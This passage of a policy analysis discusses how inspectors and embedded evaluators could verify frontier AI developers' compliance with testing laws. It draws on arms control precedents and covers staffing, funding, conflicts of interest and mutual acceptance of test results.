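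A national regulator can move much faster than the OPCW because it doesn't need the inspected party's agreement on a perimeter. It could order the cloud provider to preserve its records without telling Larkmoor, then arrive the same day with a warrant. Larkmoor could still argue about which secrets to cover, but only after inspectors had secured the files. Baker and colleagues point out that a law can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so Larkmoor wouldn't gain much by refusing to let inspectors in.

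Faster access would be harder to negotiate in an agreement between states, because governments would worry about spying and some would want time to protect military work in the same data centre. Continuous monitoring that they had agreed to in advance would probably be more useful than a right to send inspectors later.

### How much doubt to accept

None of these methods can prove that no hidden model exists, so someone has to decide how thorough the search must be. The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 broke down partly over this question. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were for suspicious tremors, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

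Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, and one was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would give a 6% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious tremors, but neither government could determine scientifically what chance was good enough. Inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy. The treaty that both governments signed later that year left out underground tests.

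Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, treats the adequacy of verification as a political judgement. Evidence can rule out some judgements but still leave several reasonable ones. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that this would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Both arguments had technical content, but it did not determine how much proof either side required.

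The same can happen with AI. An opponent of a testing law can always describe another way to hide a model, and Daley expects some objections to be political attacks presented as engineering requirements. He recommends testing evasion methods against scenarios both sides have agreed on, and publishing the uncertainty in the results.

Legislators could make the judgement explicit by setting a specific target that people could debate, such as a 90% chance of finding an undeclared training run above 10^26 operations within 30 days. The 5% gap in Larkmoor's records would be compatible with that threshold. If legislators lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, inspectors would need more complete records, and Larkmoor would have to reveal more about its work.

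### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should automatically trigger an inspection under an AI treaty. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. No government would have to make an accusation, so none would have to risk retaliation or reveal a source.

This would remove several of the reasons governments have never requested a challenge inspection. But the proposal came out of a two-day research event and leaves the choice of triggers for later. False alarms could be a serious problem. If the network checked 500 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones each time, it would produce about 60 false alarms a year. Inspectors could soon spend most of their time on innocent sites, and governments might start ignoring the alerts.

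The regulator should therefore respond to a first alert by requesting records, and a visit should follow automatically if the explanation is late or doesn't fit the data. It should also check some data centres at random, because a cheat who learned the trigger levels could keep each site just below them. The triggers would still miss Swift, whose training could look like ordinary work.

Politics would also affect the system, because governments would have to agree on the triggers and pay for the inspectors. A powerful country could insist on high thresholds or withhold its data. But it would have to do so before anyone knew which country the first alert would concern, which is a better time to bargain than after an accusation.

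A national regulator can open an investigation without waiting for a foreign government to complain. Automatic triggers would still help, because they would make it harder for officials to overlook a favoured company. The easiest trigger to build would detect skipped tests. Whenever a developer released a model above the testing threshold, the regulator's computer would look for a test report with the model's digital fingerprint. If there were none, an inquiry would open automatically that day. Officials should decide whether to suspend the release, because the report might be missing through a clerical error.

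## Choosing, paying and placing the inspectors

Under arms treaties, governments have inspected each other, set up a new inspection body such as the OPCW, or given the job to an existing one, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA. A country with a domestic AI testing law can also have its own regulator carry out tests and automatic inquiries, with help from outside specialists.

### Mutual inspection and neutral bodies

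The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements containing 99 provisions for checking compliance, dating from 1959 to 2015. Two teams analysed these provisions at a research event in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that when only two countries sign an agreement, they nearly always inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that 58 of the 61 provisions in two-country agreements work this way, compared with about 20 of the 38 in agreements among more countries. Of the other 18, about 10 rely on a body that the treaty created and about 8 on an outside one.

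Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent here for giving an AI treaty with many members its own inspectorate. The figures support this less strongly than they suggest, since even large groups of countries chose mutual inspection slightly more often than not. Their practical argument is better. If each of ten members inspected all the others, there would be 90 inspecting relationships, and a treaty with as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention would have more than 35,000. A government also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. That may be why 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge checks use institutional inspectors, as Chennery and colleagues found, though only 21% of provisions overall do.

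These counts cover only what governments wrote down, and a provision can go unused for decades, as the right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has. A treaty with several provisions counts several times, so the 99 aren't independent. The two teams also disagree on the number of agreements, with one counting 33 and the other 31. Because governments chose the arrangement that suited their situation, the figures can't show which kind of inspector catches more cheating.

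### Thirteen years outside a missile factory

Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union placed inspectors on each other's territory for years at a time. American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors in Utah checked trucks leaving factories for banned missiles. A missile is too big to hide in an ordinary truck, so inspectors at the gate could look for one without seeing how the factory worked.

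Watching one factory with a team of 30 for thirteen years took 390 person-years. But the arrangement lasted, probably in part because each government hosted the other's inspectors. If Moscow had expelled the Americans, it would have risked losing its own team in Utah.

Inspectors at an AI developer would have to work inside, where they could read records and talk to staff, because watching the gate would achieve little. The inspectors' right to stay is the feature of Votkinsk most worth copying.

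### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices since October 2026. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic supplies their desks and equipment and lets them use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. METR's reviewers saw much less under earlier terms, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much deeper access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

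OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, starting in early December, by staff of Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

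| Inspectors | Number | Time | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans at Votkinsk | 30 | 13 years | Trucks leaving the factory |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not announced | 6 weeks | A few models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |

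Of the other two assessors at OpenAI, METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. OpenAI replied that no standards exist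 yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Apollo is dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). These are first pilots, and OpenAI ran them voluntarily. But a six-week visit covering a few selected models is closer to a long inspection than to the permanent presence at Votkinsk.

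No US law gives any of these evaluators a right to be there. A month before METR moved in, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. A company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain itself in public, which gives them some protection, but much less than a treaty gave the inspectors at Votkinsk. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could put pressure on management, but it belongs to the same organisation.

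Evaluators also depend on employees who can lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators lose some access when they lose a contact who knows where the records are. A testing law should give resident evaluators a fixed term that only the regulator can cut short and protect the employees who help them.

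### Money, shares and friendships

METR doesn't take payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it free access and tokens. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Such evaluators must find money elsewhere. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

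An evaluator that refuses a developer's money has one less reason to please it. But the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to get in, and if no developer grants access, it has little to report. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment is a borderline case under that standard.

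Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be right, but frontier AI lacks accountancy's large supply of people with no connection to the client, so a strict rule today would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest.

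A law could set strict rules on testers' financial ties to AI developers and more flexible ones on friendships. Testers should own no shares in any AI developer and should not have worked recently for the developer whose models they test. They should declare close friendships, and the regulator should reassign anyone who has a partner or relative on the developer's staff. They also shouldn't discuss a job or a takeover with a developer while testing its models, or for about a year afterwards. Takeover offers are a real temptation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

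The developer shouldn't choose or pay its own tester. It would be better for the regulator to pay for tests from public funds or a levy on large developers, and to decide which tester gets which model. Larkmoor could then pay as much as before but couldn't switch to a more lenient tester. Anthropic plans to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could fund and support embedded evaluators.

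### Salaries and the seven-year limit

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They estimate that a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or about 4 to 37 times as much. The figures are rough, and a regulator wouldn't need to match the companies' salaries, because some people will take less for public work and virologists earn less than machine learning engineers. But the regulator will lose staff to the companies it inspects and should plan for that.

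The OPCW makes its staff leave after seven years. With about 100 people in its field force, it has to replace at least 14 a year, and even if everyone stayed the full term, the average inspector would have only three and a half years' experience. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a loss of expertise. But it also spreads posts among member states and keeps inspectors from growing too comfortable in the job.

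An AI regulator should drop the seven-year limit, since few good testers are likely to stay that long. It could get the same protection by moving testers to a different developer every two years. Larkmoor's regular tester would then leave the company before becoming too friendly with its staff, and the regulator would keep the tester's experience.

Budgets also differ widely. The OPCW has €83 million a year if all its members pay. The IAEA's budget is several hundred million euros, but it also covers work such as nuclear safety, and the agency's inspectors have more than 1,300 facilities to check. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, less than a fifth of the OPCW's.

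### Thirty models a year

Suppose a regulator has to test 30 models a year, and each test takes eight testers four weeks. That comes to 30 × 8 × 4 = 960 person-weeks. If a tester works 46 weeks a year, the regulator needs 960 / 46 ≈ 21 full-time testers, plus staff to run the computers, guard the files and deal with lawyers. Each test would take 160 person-days, about 20 times the average for an OPCW visit to a plant in its "other" class.

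Twenty-one testers would be enough only if the models arrived evenly through the year. On average, 30 × 4 / 52 ≈ 2.3 models would be under test at any time. Allowing for leave, 21 testers provide about 18 or 19 people on duty, enough for two teams of eight but not three. If releases came at random, three or more models would need testing at once about 40% of the time. With 36 testers, the regulator could run four tests at once, which would be enough about 92% of the time. Real releases tend to cluster because developers hurry to respond to their rivals, so even 36 might be too few.

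| Assumption | Person-weeks | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| One test per model, evenly spread | 960 | 21 |
| Plus a full retest of four flagged models | 1,088 | 24 |
| One test per model, with staff for four at once | 960 | 36 |
| Two separate evaluators for every model | 1,920 | 42 |

At $500,000 each, 36 testers would cost $18 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. At $250,000 each, they would cost $9 million, leaving $6 million of that budget for computing and everything else. The regulator could save money by keeping a core of permanent staff and calling in approved outside specialists at busy times. It would have to pay the specialists a retainer, because a virologist with a full-time job elsewhere can't take four weeks off whenever Larkmoor finishes a model.

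### Objecting to an inspector

A country can reject individual inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only in advance. The OPCW circulates its list of proposed inspectors, and each country has 30 days to say in writing whom it won't accept. Once a country has received notice of an inspection, it can't ask for anyone on the team to be removed.

OpenAI has more control over Transluce's team. Each person needs its approval before the pilot, and it can screen them for security or confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, since a developer shouldn't have to admit someone who is about to join a competitor. A law could allow the same objections within the 30 days that the model confidentiality clause gives developers. An independent official would rule on them, and after that, Larkmoor could object only on the basis of new facts.

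Testers also need a right to refuse a test. They might have a conflict of interest, think the test environment is unsafe, or judge that three days with a model isn't enough for a meaningful result. A refusal should never count as a pass, because a developer could then get a model cleared by offering terms that no careful tester would accept.

### Which inspectors for which agreement

For a domestic law, the best choice is a national regulator with its own testers and a pool of outside specialists, because it can demand access, handle classified information and keep a developer from picking a friendly tester. Resident evaluators would also be useful at the largest developers, because they would notice a model like Swift that never reaches the testing queue. Chennery and colleagues also recommend that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate later.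 This advice is sensible and governments can act on it now, although the paper's data provide little evidence for or against it because the database covers inspections between states.

An agreement between two rivals, such as the United States and China, would probably need mutual inspection. Each side would trust its own experts most, and a side that obstructed the other's inspectors would risk losing its own access. For an agreement with many members, a new body makes more sense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against making the IAEA responsible for AI and would model a new organisation on the OPCW, particularly in how it works with industry. The IAEA has long experience of inspecting reluctant governments, but its inspectors specialise in nuclear material and already have a full workload.

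No kind of inspectorate can make powerful governments act on what it finds. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, gives the example of Iran, which IAEA inspectors found had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reported to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and then a deal with extensive inspections that took effect in 2016. The United States left the deal two years later.

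### Accepting another country's result

If five countries each tested all 30 models, they would need 4,800 person-weeks, or about 104 testers in total. If one country tested each model and the other four each repeated a tenth of the work, the total would fall to 1,344 person-weeks, or about 29 testers. Developers would save time too, since Heron would go through one full test instead of five.

Chemical safety testing is a good precedent. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality standards. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Under a similar AI agreement, Britain could accept an American measurement of what Heron can do and still set a lower limit for release.

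This would need shared test methods, inspections of each other's testers and proficiency tests that both governments trusted. It would also need more openness than the United States offers. A foreign regulator can't judge a result from a classified benchmark with a secret threshold, and might suspect Washington of being lenient with American companies. Joint testing is the easiest way to begin, and the British and American institutes already did it with OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2024.

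Governments could accept a finding of dangerous capability more readily than a clean result, because the finding is easier to verify. A government should accept a clean result only from testers it has approved, and should repeat some of the work itself. Rivals may not agree even to that, so Chinese and American testers might have to run the test together.

Belfield proposes an international agency that would check national regulators instead of testing every model. Countries without an approved system couldn't import the most advanced AI chips. The agency could be fairly small, and most governments would have a strong reason to cooperate. The threat of an import ban would be least effective against the United States, which has great influence over the chip supply and is home to many of the developers that most need testing.
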